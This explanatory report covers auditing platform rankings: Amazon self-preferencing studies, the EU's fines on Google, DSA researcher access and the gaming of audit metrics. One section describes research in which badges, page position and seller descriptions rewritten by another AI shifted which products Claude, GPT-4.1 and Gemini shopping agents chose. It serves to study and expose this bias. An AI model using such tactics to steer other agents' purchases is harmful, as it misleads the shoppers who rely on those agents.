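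TikTok's experiment could help separate these explanations, because random assignment puts about the same proportion of distressed people in each group. If people with the safeguard saw fewer such videos and also searched for them less, the feed was creating some of the demand. If one user in 1,000 makes such a search in a given month, that would be about 15,000 people in the control group and 135,000 in the safeguard group, enough to reliably detect a relative difference of about 2.5%.

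If most of the demand comes from users themselves, the Commission's remedies would protect only some of them. Ignoring viewing time would help users who can't stop watching sad videos they don't want, but those who search for such videos, like them and ask for more would still get them from a feed that follows explicit preferences. Protecting these users would require a limit on repetition that overrides their preferences, and someone would have to decide how many sad videos are too many. TikTok already applies such a limit through its dispersion system, but its risk assessment doesn't state what the limit is.

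## Rankings that favour the platform's own or paying products

Commercial bias looks easier to test for than harm from sad videos, because an auditor can usually find out who owns each product. The auditor still has to work out whether the ranking is justified, for example when Amazon lists its own batteries above those of rival brands.

Self-preferencing means that a platform ranks its own products above rivals' for reasons other than their value to the user. Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2023), in *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, point out that counting how often a platform's products rank at the top can't establish self-preferencing, because those products may be cheaper or better. If a shop's own kettle costs £20 and an equally good rival costs £30, most buyers would want to see the cheaper one first.

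### Two tests and how they fail

One test compares positions after adjusting for things that buyers care about, such as price, ratings and past sales:

position = α + β × own + γ × traits + error

Here "own" is 1 for the platform's products and 0 for everyone else's. If β is −5, the platform's products rank five places nearer the top than rival products with the same recorded traits. The test doesn't account for unrecorded traits. If the platform's towels are softer and star ratings don't reflect that, a better rank due to softness will look like favouritism.

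The other test compares the sales of products ranked in the same position. Suppose products in third place sell 100 units a day on average, but the platform's own products in third place sell only 70. They sell less than their position predicts, which suggests that the platform placed them too high. The auditor doesn't need to know why buyers like a product, but does need sales data and a good estimate of how much position itself affects sales.

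Both tests can miss a platform's bias because the platform influences the data they use. Past sales partly result from earlier rankings, as likes and follower counts do. If the platform's kettle has outsold an identical rival only because it ranked higher for a year, adjusting for sales will bring β close to zero. Similarly, if sellers get a delivery badge mainly by paying for the platform's own warehouses, adjusting for the badge treats that advantage as legitimate.

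The outcome test fails when the platform can raise a product's sales by means other than its ranking. If products in third place normally sell 100 units a day, and a "recommended" badge lifts a third-placed kettle's sales from 70 to 100, the test does not detect that the kettle was ranked too high.

### Audits of Amazon

The best-known audit, The Markup's *How We Analyzed Amazon’s Treatment of Its “Brands” in Search Results* (2021), is now mainly of historical interest. Journalists ran 11,342 popular searches on one day in January 2021, from a browser that wasn't logged in, and analysed the 3,492 whose first page included one of Amazon's own products or a brand sold only on Amazon.

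| Kind of product | Share of all places | Share of top spots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsored | 17.3% | 59.7% |
| Amazon brands and exclusives | 5.8% | 19.5% |
| Competing brands | 76.9% | 20.8% |

Advertisers had bought most of the top spots. Amazon's own products got almost half of the remaining top spots, although they filled only 7% of unsponsored places overall.

The journalists then trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict which of the first two unsponsored products on a page ranked higher. Using seven features, it was correct for 73.2% of pairs. Removing the feature for Amazon's brands lowered accuracy to 63.5%, a much larger drop than removing any other feature caused. One of the seven was a random number, and removing it lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, so the 1.3 points lost by removing star ratings may well be noise. The journalists left out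 price because pack sizes varied, so lower prices for Amazon products could explain part of the result.

Amazon denied favouring its brands in search. About 84% of its top-placed products carried the label "featured from our brands", and Amazon said these were "merchandising placements", not search results or advertisements. The page's source code placed them in the search results and tagged them as sponsored. If an auditor accepts Amazon's description, an Amazon product was the ordinary top result in only about 3% of the searches. The finding therefore depends heavily on whether a slot that a shop reserves for itself counts as part of the ranking. I would count it, since it takes the same place on the shopper's screen.

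Recommendations on product pages raise the same issue. Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues report in *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (2024) that Amazon's own batteries appeared on average in 520 sponsored recommendations and 46 organic ones. The gap suggests that Amazon promoted its batteries mostly through advertising space. Any heavy advertiser might show a similar gap, though, so a better test would compare Amazon with rival brands that advertise as much. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because Amazon keeps the money when it pays for its own advertising space.

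Later economic studies tried harder to compare similar products. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, used a browser extension to record what volunteers saw when they searched. Amazon's brands ranked above products with similar recorded traits, and the boost was 30% to 60% as large as that for sponsored products.

Jürgensmeier and Skiera reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Amazon's German, French and British sites. They measured each product's visibility across a whole site:

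V = Σ N_k × f(rank_k)

N_k is the number of searches for keyword k, and f is the expected chance of a click at the product's rank. A product with a 30% chance of a click on 1,000 searches and a 2% chance on 10,000 others has a visibility of 300 + 200 = 500.

Their first study followed the same products over time as the default seller switched between Amazon and other companies. The design is clever because the product's quality stays the same. Amazon's offers were significantly more visible in only one of eight samples, by 4.9%. If the tests were independent, unbiased rankings would produce at least one such result about a third of the time. But an earlier study found that the default seller changes every 82 hours on average. If Amazon's ranker responds to several weeks of data, the design could miss a real preference.

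The second study compared Amazon Basics products with similar private-label products from other sellers. After adjustment for variables including sales rank and Prime delivery, the Amazon products were 46% to 50% *less* visible. A platform can influence both of those variables.

Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, analysed over 8 million search results from 22 Amazon sites. After a basic adjustment for product traits, Amazon's products ranked 24 places higher on average than others. Waldfogel accepts that unrecorded traits could explain such a gap. A later change in the rankings is more useful evidence. In September 2023 the EU named Amazon a "gatekeeper", a platform that faces special rules because so many businesses rely on it to reach customers. Soon afterwards Amazon's advantage fell from 30 places to 20, while other major brands'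 positions didn't change.

Amazon's products are unlikely to have become much worse in a few weeks, so about ten of the 30 places were probably due to a choice by Amazon. The other 20 could reflect favouritism or quality. The fall also occurred outside Europe, so either Amazon changed its ranking worldwide or something other than the EU's decision caused the fall.

The studies disagree partly because they counted different things. An Amazon product can hold a reserved top spot for a few searches and still have low visibility across the site. The studies also covered different countries, and their adjustments ranged from rudimentary to so thorough that they may have removed some of the bias. There is good evidence that Amazon gave its brands extra prominence, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

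### Who loses?

In 2020 Amazon defended its reserved spots as a normal part of retail, and supermarkets also put their own brands at eye level. Critics answer that sellers can't easily go elsewhere. According to The Markup, Amazon handled about 40% of online purchases in the United States in 2021, and Walmart, its nearest competitor, handled about 5%.

Shoppers may lose less from such rankings than rival sellers do. *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2025) reports a field experiment that hid Amazon's brands from some shoppers on its American site. They bought similar products instead and were no more likely to shop at other retailers. Farronato and colleagues then used a model to estimate the effect of keeping the brands but ranking them lower, and found no overall gain for consumers. Some shoppers particularly like these brands and benefit from finding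 them near the top.

An auditor who finds self-preferencing therefore hasn't yet shown that consumers are worse off. Rivals may still have a valid complaint, because they lose sales whether or not shoppers mind.

### The EU's rule

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) deals with competition and is separate from the Digital Services Act. Under Article 6(5), a gatekeeper must not treat its own services and products more favourably than similar ones from third parties "in ranking and related indexing and crawling". It must also apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to ranking.

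On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €460 million for breaking this rule in its search engine. It found that Google displayed its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports services more prominently than rivals', according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The rest of the €890 million was for restrictions in Google's app store. The full decision, the European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026), also covers translation and games.

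The Commission didn't need either of the statistical tests. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services in EU search* describes the three things it had to establish:

- Google offers a service distinct from its search engine, in or beside the results.
- Other companies offer similar services that also rank there.
- Google treats its own service more favourably.

"Ranking" here covers all kinds of prominence, including pictures, the amount of information and what users can do on the page. For example, Google showed people who searched for "play solitaire" a playable game it had written itself. The Commission also held that it had no duty to investigate harm. The rule is therefore much easier to enforce when formats differ, because a regulator can compare them by looking at the page. In a list like Amazon's, where all products have the same format, a regulator would still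 have to show that the platform's product ranks higher than it should, and would face the statistical problems again.

Google had 60 days to comply or risk further penalties. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* that on 8 September the company introduced a new European results page, which shows one specialised search engine at the top and two more below it in less detail. A row of hotels, airlines and restaurants follows, without live prices. Google called this the biggest drop in quality in its search engine's history, but every figure behind that claim came from Google.

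Hyman, Rahmati and Franklyn (2026), in *Remedies for Self-Preferencing*, found that EU measures in 2017 and 2024 clearly changed the layout and labels of Google's results page. A new layout doesn't guarantee rivals more business, so it would be worth knowing whether they gained visitors. Since users outside the EU kept the old page, Google could also publish how often people inside and outside the EU had to search again, before and after the change.

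The decision doesn't cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, which answer searches in prose. The Commission and Google are still discussing how the decision's principles apply to these features.

### AI assistants that choose products

An AI assistant can pick a product for someone who never sees the list. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop and asked three models to each pick one product for a typical person. The shop showed eight listings, based on real Amazon products, in two rows of four. They ran the test for eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines.

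For each kind, they generated 500 versions of the page with random positions and badges, and with random changes to prices, ratings and review counts. Because the badges were random, hidden differences in quality couldn't explain their effects. The researchers then fitted a model in which a listing's chance of selection is

P_j = exp(U_j) / Σ exp(U_k)

where U is a score that adds up the effects of position, badges and other traits. Suppose a listing starts with a 10% chance, so that it has a weight of 1 and the other seven have a combined weight of 9. For GPT-4.1, an "Overall Pick" badge adds 0.802 to U, which multiplies the listing's weight by 2.23. Its chance becomes 2.23 / (2.23 + 9), or 19.9%.

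The table shows how various changes affect this listing. The last two rows are calculated from the published coefficients, with the other listings held fixed.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
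| Top row instead of bottom | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Top row with "Sponsored" label | 25% | 20% | 11% |

All three models penalised listings labelled as sponsored. But an advertiser usually buys a better position along with the label, and for two of the models the gain from the position far outweighed the penalty for the label. The "Overall Pick" badge matters even more for self-preferencing, because a shop that gave it to its own products could steer the models without moving those products up the page.

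GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the last two. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and position still affected their choices when they got a plain text list instead of a web page.

The effect of brand is harder to judge because the researchers didn't randomise brand names. Claude chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time, and some brands of stapler, including Amazon Basics, were never chosen. These gaps could reflect other features of the products. An auditor could isolate the effect of brand by swapping the names on otherwise identical listings. The same method would show whether an assistant favours products from its own developer, which the researchers didn't test.

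Sellers can also tailor their product descriptions to the AI models that choose between products. The researchers gave a second AI model a product's listing and its rivals' market shares, and asked it to rewrite the description without inventing features. They compared 200 choices made before the rewrite with 200 made after. On average, the product's share rose by 2.7 percentage points when Claude was choosing, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini.

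The change was significant in only six of the 24 combinations of product and model, but the gains in those six were large, up to 23.6 points for a phone cover. Two hundred choices are too few to reliably detect a shift of less than about six points, so some of the other 18 rewrites may have worked too.

The mock shop had no product pages, and the imaginary customer had no particular needs, so real assistants may behave differently. The models are also more than a year old. Gemini switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top one after an update during the study, so these figures may not describe current assistants.

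### Auditing an answer instead of a list

An auditor can record a product's position in a ranked list, but the order in which an assistant mentions products may not show which one its answer favours. The answer may name one product first with a warning and another second with warm praise, so the auditor needs a coding scheme, such as one that separates products the assistant recommends, merely mentions or advises against. The auditor should hide product ownership and paid placement from the people or software applying the scheme.

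An auditor also can't tell from a product's absence alone whether the assistant rejected it or never found it. In a mock shop, the auditor controls the candidate products and can tell the difference, but on a live service this usually requires the company's records.

Answers also vary between runs, as the study of AI search engines in Switzerland found for cited sources, so one answer that recommends an advertiser is weak evidence of favouritism. Suppose an assistant names a brand in 30% of answers before an advertising campaign and 42% afterwards, while similar brands that didn't advertise rise from 30% to 33%. The best estimate of the campaign's effect is 9 points. But with 200 answers before and 200 after, the margin of error on the advertiser's 12-point rise alone is about 9 points either way. The auditor would need many more answers, and should collect them from many differently worded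 questions, because 200 answers to one question mostly measure how the assistant handles that question.

### When a label still misleads

Labels can fail because they are missing or because people don't understand them. The Markup found that 37% of Amazon's brands and exclusives in its sample had neither a label nor a well-known Amazon name. In its survey of 1,000 American adults, about 90% didn't recognise Solimo or Goodthreads as Amazon brands.

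The survey also asked what people expected the first unsponsored result to be. Almost half said the best-selling, best-rated or cheapest product, and only 17% said one of Amazon's brands. In 2024, Jürgensmeier and Skiera asked 300 British shoppers more directly about favouritism, and 78% thought Amazon favoured the products it supplies. People may suspect favouritism in general but not recognise it in a particular result.

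A clear label can also leave much of the effect in place. In the British election experiment on search engines, labels on individual results cut the effect of a biased ranking by about two-thirds. A labelled advertisement misleads people if they still believe the product earned its position, but not merely because it influences them, since advertisers openly pay for attention. An auditor can test this by showing people the page and asking why the product comes first. If many answer that it has the best reviews, the label isn't working.

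When people shop through an AI assistant, they may never see a shop's disclosure that a placement was paid for. The assistant may read the word "sponsored" on the shop's page, choose the product partly because it was at the top, and tell the user only that it is the best option. A "sponsored" label beside the assistant's answer would help, but the user would still have to guess whether the assistant would have recommended the product without the payment.

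An auditor could measure how ownership and payment affect an assistant's recommendations by giving it the same request and the same products twice, once with the information about owners and payments and once without it, and repeating this many times with the products in random order. The version without this information would also have to remove the paid position, because removing only the label would leave the main benefit of paying. If the assistant picks the advertiser's product 40% of the time with payment and 25% without, payment changed 15 choices in every 100. Users can't learn how often this happens from a label that says only "sponsored".

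## Access to evidence and the gaming of audit metrics

Outside auditors often can't settle a dispute because the company holds the decisive records. TikTok can find out how many minors get feeds full of sad videos, for example, and the maker of a shopping assistant can find out whether the assistant rejected a product or never found it. Laws can force companies to hand over more of this evidence. But once a company knows which number a regulator will check, it can improve the number without fixing the problem.

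### What each kind of access can establish

Suppose the complaint is that a video app fills some teenagers' feeds with sad videos. An auditor could look for evidence in six places:

| Source of evidence | What it could establish | What would stay unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public outputs, including test accounts | The feed fills with sad videos if an account lingers on them | How many real teenagers behave like that account |
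| Donated data | What the donors saw and did | Whether other users have similar feeds |
| Research interface | How many sad videos there are and how often people view them | Who saw them, and in what order |
| Published code | Whether viewing time raises a video's score | What the trained model predicts for any user |
| Internal logs | How many teenagers got mostly sad videos, and for how long | Whether the videos affected them |
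| Internal experiments | Whether another ranking reduces exposure, use or distress | Anything the company didn't measure |

Donated data comes from real people, but it is a poor way to study rare harms. If 1% of teenagers have feeds full of sad videos, a sample of 500 teenage donors will include about five of them. With five cases, the auditor could say only that the true rate is probably between 0.3% and 2.3%. Even this range assumes affected teenagers are as likely to donate as anyone else. The company's logs cover every user, so they avoid both problems.

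A research API lets approved researchers retrieve a platform's data with code. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compared the data these APIs provide with what users see, and concluded that researchers get a partial and distorted view. Platforms vet these researchers extensively and restrict where they can analyse the data. Yet ordinary users and search engines can access more of the same public content, and commercial scraping firms routinely collect richer datasets.

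Auditors can't tell from logs what would have happened under a different ranking. Finding out takes an experiment, and outsiders then depend on the company to describe it fully. For example, Meta made emergency ranking changes during its 2020 election study, and readers needed to know this but weren't told.

Auditors can combine these sources. Test accounts are a cheap way to find a possible problem, logs can show how common it is, and an experiment can show whether a change to the ranker reduces it.

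### What the DSA requires

The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Three of its articles set up a yearly cycle:

- Article 34 requires each company to assess the systemic risks of its service at least once a year, and before it launches a feature that is likely to affect them critically. The risks concern illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public debate, and health, including the well-being of minors. The company has to consider how its recommender contributes.
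- Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against these risks. Testing and changing the recommender is one of the listed options.
- Article 37 requires the company to pay for an independent audit of its compliance at least once a year. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative.

Article 37 audits check whether a company met its legal duties, so a company that took reasonable steps can pass even if its feed still harms some users. The law sets no numerical limits, which leaves much to the judgement of companies and auditors. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) proposes a decision tree for assessing risks to fundamental rights. The assessor works through the parts of the service and the people affected before rating the risks, which makes the reasoning easier for others to check. The tree can't supply the standard of harm that the law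 lacks, and its developers have yet to validate it with practitioners.

The Commission has started to challenge the content of companies' risk assessments, as in its two preliminary findings against TikTok. On 3 December 2026 it also preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users of Facebook and Instagram from scam advertisements. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that millions of these ads had generated billions of impressions in the EU. Impressions measure exposure, not how many people lost money. According to the Commission, Meta's first four annual assessments identified the risk, but it stayed largely unchanged.

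### How researchers get data

Under Article 40, regulators can demand whatever they need to check compliance, including explanations of how a recommender works. Researchers have one route to public data and another to data that only the company can see.

For public data, such as posts and their view counts, researchers apply directly to the platform. They have had this right since 2023, but *Puppets or partners?* (2026) cites evaluations showing that platforms delay or refuse requests. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA, partly for obstructing such access. X had imposed narrow eligibility rules and tight quotas, reviewed applications slowly and blocked scraping. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the decision bars platforms from using prices to restrict research, rejecting people because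 of their affiliation or location, or banning scraping by contract.

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the DSA. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* reported that X will give researchers free access through its API and process applications faster. The Commission accepted the plan even though the Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had found it inadequate overall, according to MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026). X has until about mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan, and an external auditor will check the results.

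Barhebréus notes in *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny* that the Commission also made a preliminary finding against TikTok over researcher access in October 2025. The commitments from Meta that the Commission made binding on 30 November 2026 cover how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, not researcher access.

Researchers need approval from a national regulator to access non-public data. This route opened on 29 October 2025, when the delegated act setting out detailed rules took effect. It can cover data on how a recommender operates, according to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025). Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, be able to keep the data secure, and request only what is necessary and proportionate. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, tells them to consider first whether public data would be enough (*Vetted Researcher Data Access*).

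Researchers must ask only for necessary data, but *Puppets or partners?* points out that they may not know enough about a company's records to specify what they need. For instance, to test how TikTok breaks up runs of similar videos, a researcher would have to know whether TikTok records which videos it moved to do so. The delegated act makes companies publish inventories of their data, but it doesn't settle which categories they must provide. *Puppets or partners?* proposes a mandatory minimum, which would give researchers a starting point.

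It is too early to judge researcher access under the EU's Digital Services Act. The Commission and several national regulators have met with platforms to support the first requests, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances DSA researcher access with platform roundtable*.

### The United States and Britain

No federal law in the United States gives outside researchers a comparable right to platform data. Much of the internal evidence there comes from lawsuits, state investigations and leaks, as with TikTok's experiment on 15 million users. These sources can be revealing, but they depend on someone suing or leaking, and the documents they produce are rarely a fair sample. The US government also opposes some EU enforcement. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the government has announced it will join X's attempt to overturn the €120 million fine.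 El Plural's *Bruselas planta cara a EEUU y defenderá ante la Justicia la multa* (2026) reports that the Commission says it will defend the fine in court.

Britain's Online Safety Act gives the regulator, Ofcom, broad powers to demand information, but doesn't require a yearly independent audit. A 2025 law allows ministers to create a scheme for researcher access. In its child-safety rules, Ofcom identifies personalised recommendations as a main route by which children encounter harmful content. In a 2025 consultation, it recommended that platforms collect safety metrics when they test recommenders.

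### When a published metric becomes a target

Suppose a classifier scores videos for harm, and a regulator limits the average score of the videos an app recommends to minors. The app could meet the limit by recommending fewer harmful videos, or by recommending the same videos with captions that the classifier scores lower. The second option is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target.

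Burnat and Davidson (2026) study this problem mathematically in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*. They note that a platform controls many details that can change a score without changing the harm, including the thumbnail, the caption, the automatic summary and which of several near-identical posts it shows.

In their proposal, the auditor publishes rules for grouping equivalent versions of an item into a class. Their example uses HateCheck, a public set of test cases for hate-speech detectors. One class contains four sentences that express hatred of women and differ only in wording.

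Let x_v be the share of recommendations that go to version v, and m(v) its score from 0 to 1. The platform's overall score is

M = Σ x_v m(v)

and it passes the audit if M is no higher than the published limit. In Burnat and Davidson's main example, one harmful item has a version that scores 0.95 and another that scores 0.15. If the limit is 0.20, a platform could recommend only the second version and pass, even though everything it recommends is harmful.

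They solve this by giving every version the highest score in its class. Both versions of this item then count as 0.95, so swapping one for the other changes nothing.

This also gives the regulator a guarantee. Let H be the share of recommendations that are harmful, and α the lowest class score among the harmful classes. Each harmful recommendation contributes at least α, so M is at least αH, which means that

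H ≤ M / α

In the example α is 0.85, so a platform that meets the limit of 0.20 can have a harmful share of at most 0.20 / 0.85 = 0.235. If each version keeps its own score, the lowest score for a harmful version is 0.10, and the bound becomes 0.20 / 0.10 = 2.0. Since a share can't exceed 1, this bound places no limit on the harmful share.

Burnat and Davidson also calculated what a platform would recommend if it wanted as much engagement as possible within the limit of 0.20. They compared three scoring methods:

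| Score given to each version | Guaranteed maximum harmful share | Harmful share the platform would choose | Engagement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its own | None | 100% | 0.820 |
| The average for its class | 42.1% | 14.6% | 0.683 |
| The highest in its class | 23.5% | 7.4% | 0.672 |

With the highest-score method, the platform's best choice is well below the guaranteed maximum because harmless items also have scores. The most engaging harmless item scores 0.14, which leaves little room for anything harmful. The platform loses 18% of its engagement under this method, so it would have a reason to resist.

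### What the guarantee assumes

Burnat and Davidson used synthetic tests. They chose the scores and engagement values themselves, and usually made the low-scoring harmful version slightly more engaging than the original. In 500 randomly generated examples, the platform's best choice was on average 100% harmful under ordinary scoring and 11.6% harmful under the highest-score method. They also ran an example with real HateCheck categories, but invented the scores. These results show that a platform could game a metric in this way, but they are not evidence that any platform has done so.

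The proof doesn't depend on those values, but it does require several other things to be true:

- All versions in a class are equally harmful, and the auditor has labelled them correctly.
- The auditor's list includes every version the platform can show.
- The classifier gives a high score to at least one version in each harmful class. If the highest score in one class is 0.05, the bound rises to 4.
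- The auditor knows the true share of recommendations that each version gets.

Labelling errors weaken the guarantee by a known amount. If the chance of a wrong label is at most η for every version, the bound on expected harm becomes M / α + η. With a limit of 0.20, an α of 0.90 and an η of 0.18, that is about 0.40. The error rate must be at most η for each version, not just on average. If the auditor wrongly labels one of 50 versions as harmless, the average error is only 2%, but the platform could recommend only that version.

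Burnat and Davidson estimate that checking a class of 20 versions, with three raters for each, takes about an hour of labelling. They haven't yet tried this in a real audit.

The grouping rules also affect the bound. In one of the paper's examples, a stricter rule for equivalence split a harmful pair into two classes, which lowered α from 0.85 to 0.10 and changed the bound from 23.5% to a useless value. A company therefore has an incentive to argue that two versions of a harmful post aren't equivalent.

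The highest-score method can also penalise good content. If the classifier wrongly gives a high score to one version of a news report about suicide, every version gets that score, and the platform may stop recommending the report.

The limit also covers only the average across users, so for rabbit holes a regulator would need a limit on individual feeds as well.

### Weaknesses that better scoring can't fix

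Burnat and Davidson say their method addresses only one of at least six ways an audit can go wrong. The others are lobbying over the rules, evading the classifier, users manipulating the ranker, sampling error, and harm moving to another platform. Auditors also face problems with how they collect data and who pays them.

A platform could recognise test accounts and give them a cleaner feed. Volkswagen similarly programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Platforms already look for automated accounts, and TikTok shut down some of those used in the 2024 election audit. That doesn't mean it treated the remaining accounts differently, but auditors should check. They could replay volunteers' viewing histories on test accounts and compare the two sets of feeds. If harmful videos make up 15% of the volunteers' feeds and 5% of the test accounts' feeds, the test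 accounts don't reliably show what the volunteers see, whatever the reason for the difference.

The system can also change during a study, as X's often does, so the auditor needs to know which version of the ranker produced the result. Regulators could require companies to keep a dated record of ranking changes. They could also choose audit dates at random, so that a company can't improve its feed for the audit and then change it back.

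Paid auditors have a conflict of interest. Article 37 provides some protection. The fee can't depend on the result, the auditor can't sell the company related services in the year before or after the audit, and no firm can audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, so a firm may worry that a negative opinion will lose it next year's contract. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) cites research that found the independence of DSA auditors unclear, and presents this as a reason to give independent researchers access to data. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) cites work on the related risk of capture, in which auditors come to serve the companies they are supposed to check.

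A stronger arrangement would have companies pay into a common fund and let the regulator assign the auditors. This would remove the incentive to please a client, though auditors might then feel pressure to please the regulator. Under either system, a second team could repeat a random sample of each auditor's tests, which would make careless or lenient work easier to detect.

### The companies' case for limiting access

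Companies give three main reasons for restricting access: users' privacy, trade secrets and the risk of abuse.

Privacy is the strongest of these. A viewing history can reveal someone's illness, religion or sexuality, and removing their name may not protect them, because few people watch exactly the same videos. Researchers have also misused data. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic's app collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users, and that data ended up with a political consultancy.

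Many audits don't need individual histories. To find out how common rabbit holes are, for example, an auditor needs only the number of users whose feeds exceeded a given share of sad videos. When researchers do need personal data, they can analyse it on a secure system without taking a copy away. EU data-protection law still applies, and *Beyond Disinformation* describes a tension between it and the DSA, because the DSA makes data easier to get but privacy rules make it harder to process. The privacy argument is weaker for public posts, because commercial scraping firms already collect them.

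The strength of the trade-secret argument depends on what the auditor asks for. A competitor could learn a lot from a trained ranking model, but very little from the finding that a safeguard reduced sad videos by 10%. Article 40 allows a company to object if a request for non-public data would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but the company must then propose another way to provide suitable data. X's decision to publish its code and weights suggests that at least some of this information is less commercially sensitive than companies claim.

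Companies also warn that spammers and propagandists would use details of a ranker to promote their posts. Ofcom's 2025 consultation lists the gaming of recommenders by bad actors as a major risk. Secrecy doesn't prevent gaming, as the campaign for Călin Georgescu on TikTok showed, but publishing the exact rules for detecting spam would probably make it easier. Companies could give such details only to regulators and vetted researchers, or publish them after a delay.

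Regulators use a similar argument when they keep their own tests secret, as the Commission has done in the TikTok case. Auditors could let outsiders check more of the work by publishing the definition of harm, the scoring method and the limit in advance, and keeping the test accounts and dates secret until the audit is over. Burnat and Davidson's method would suit this, because its guarantee holds even if the company knows exactly how the auditor will score each item.
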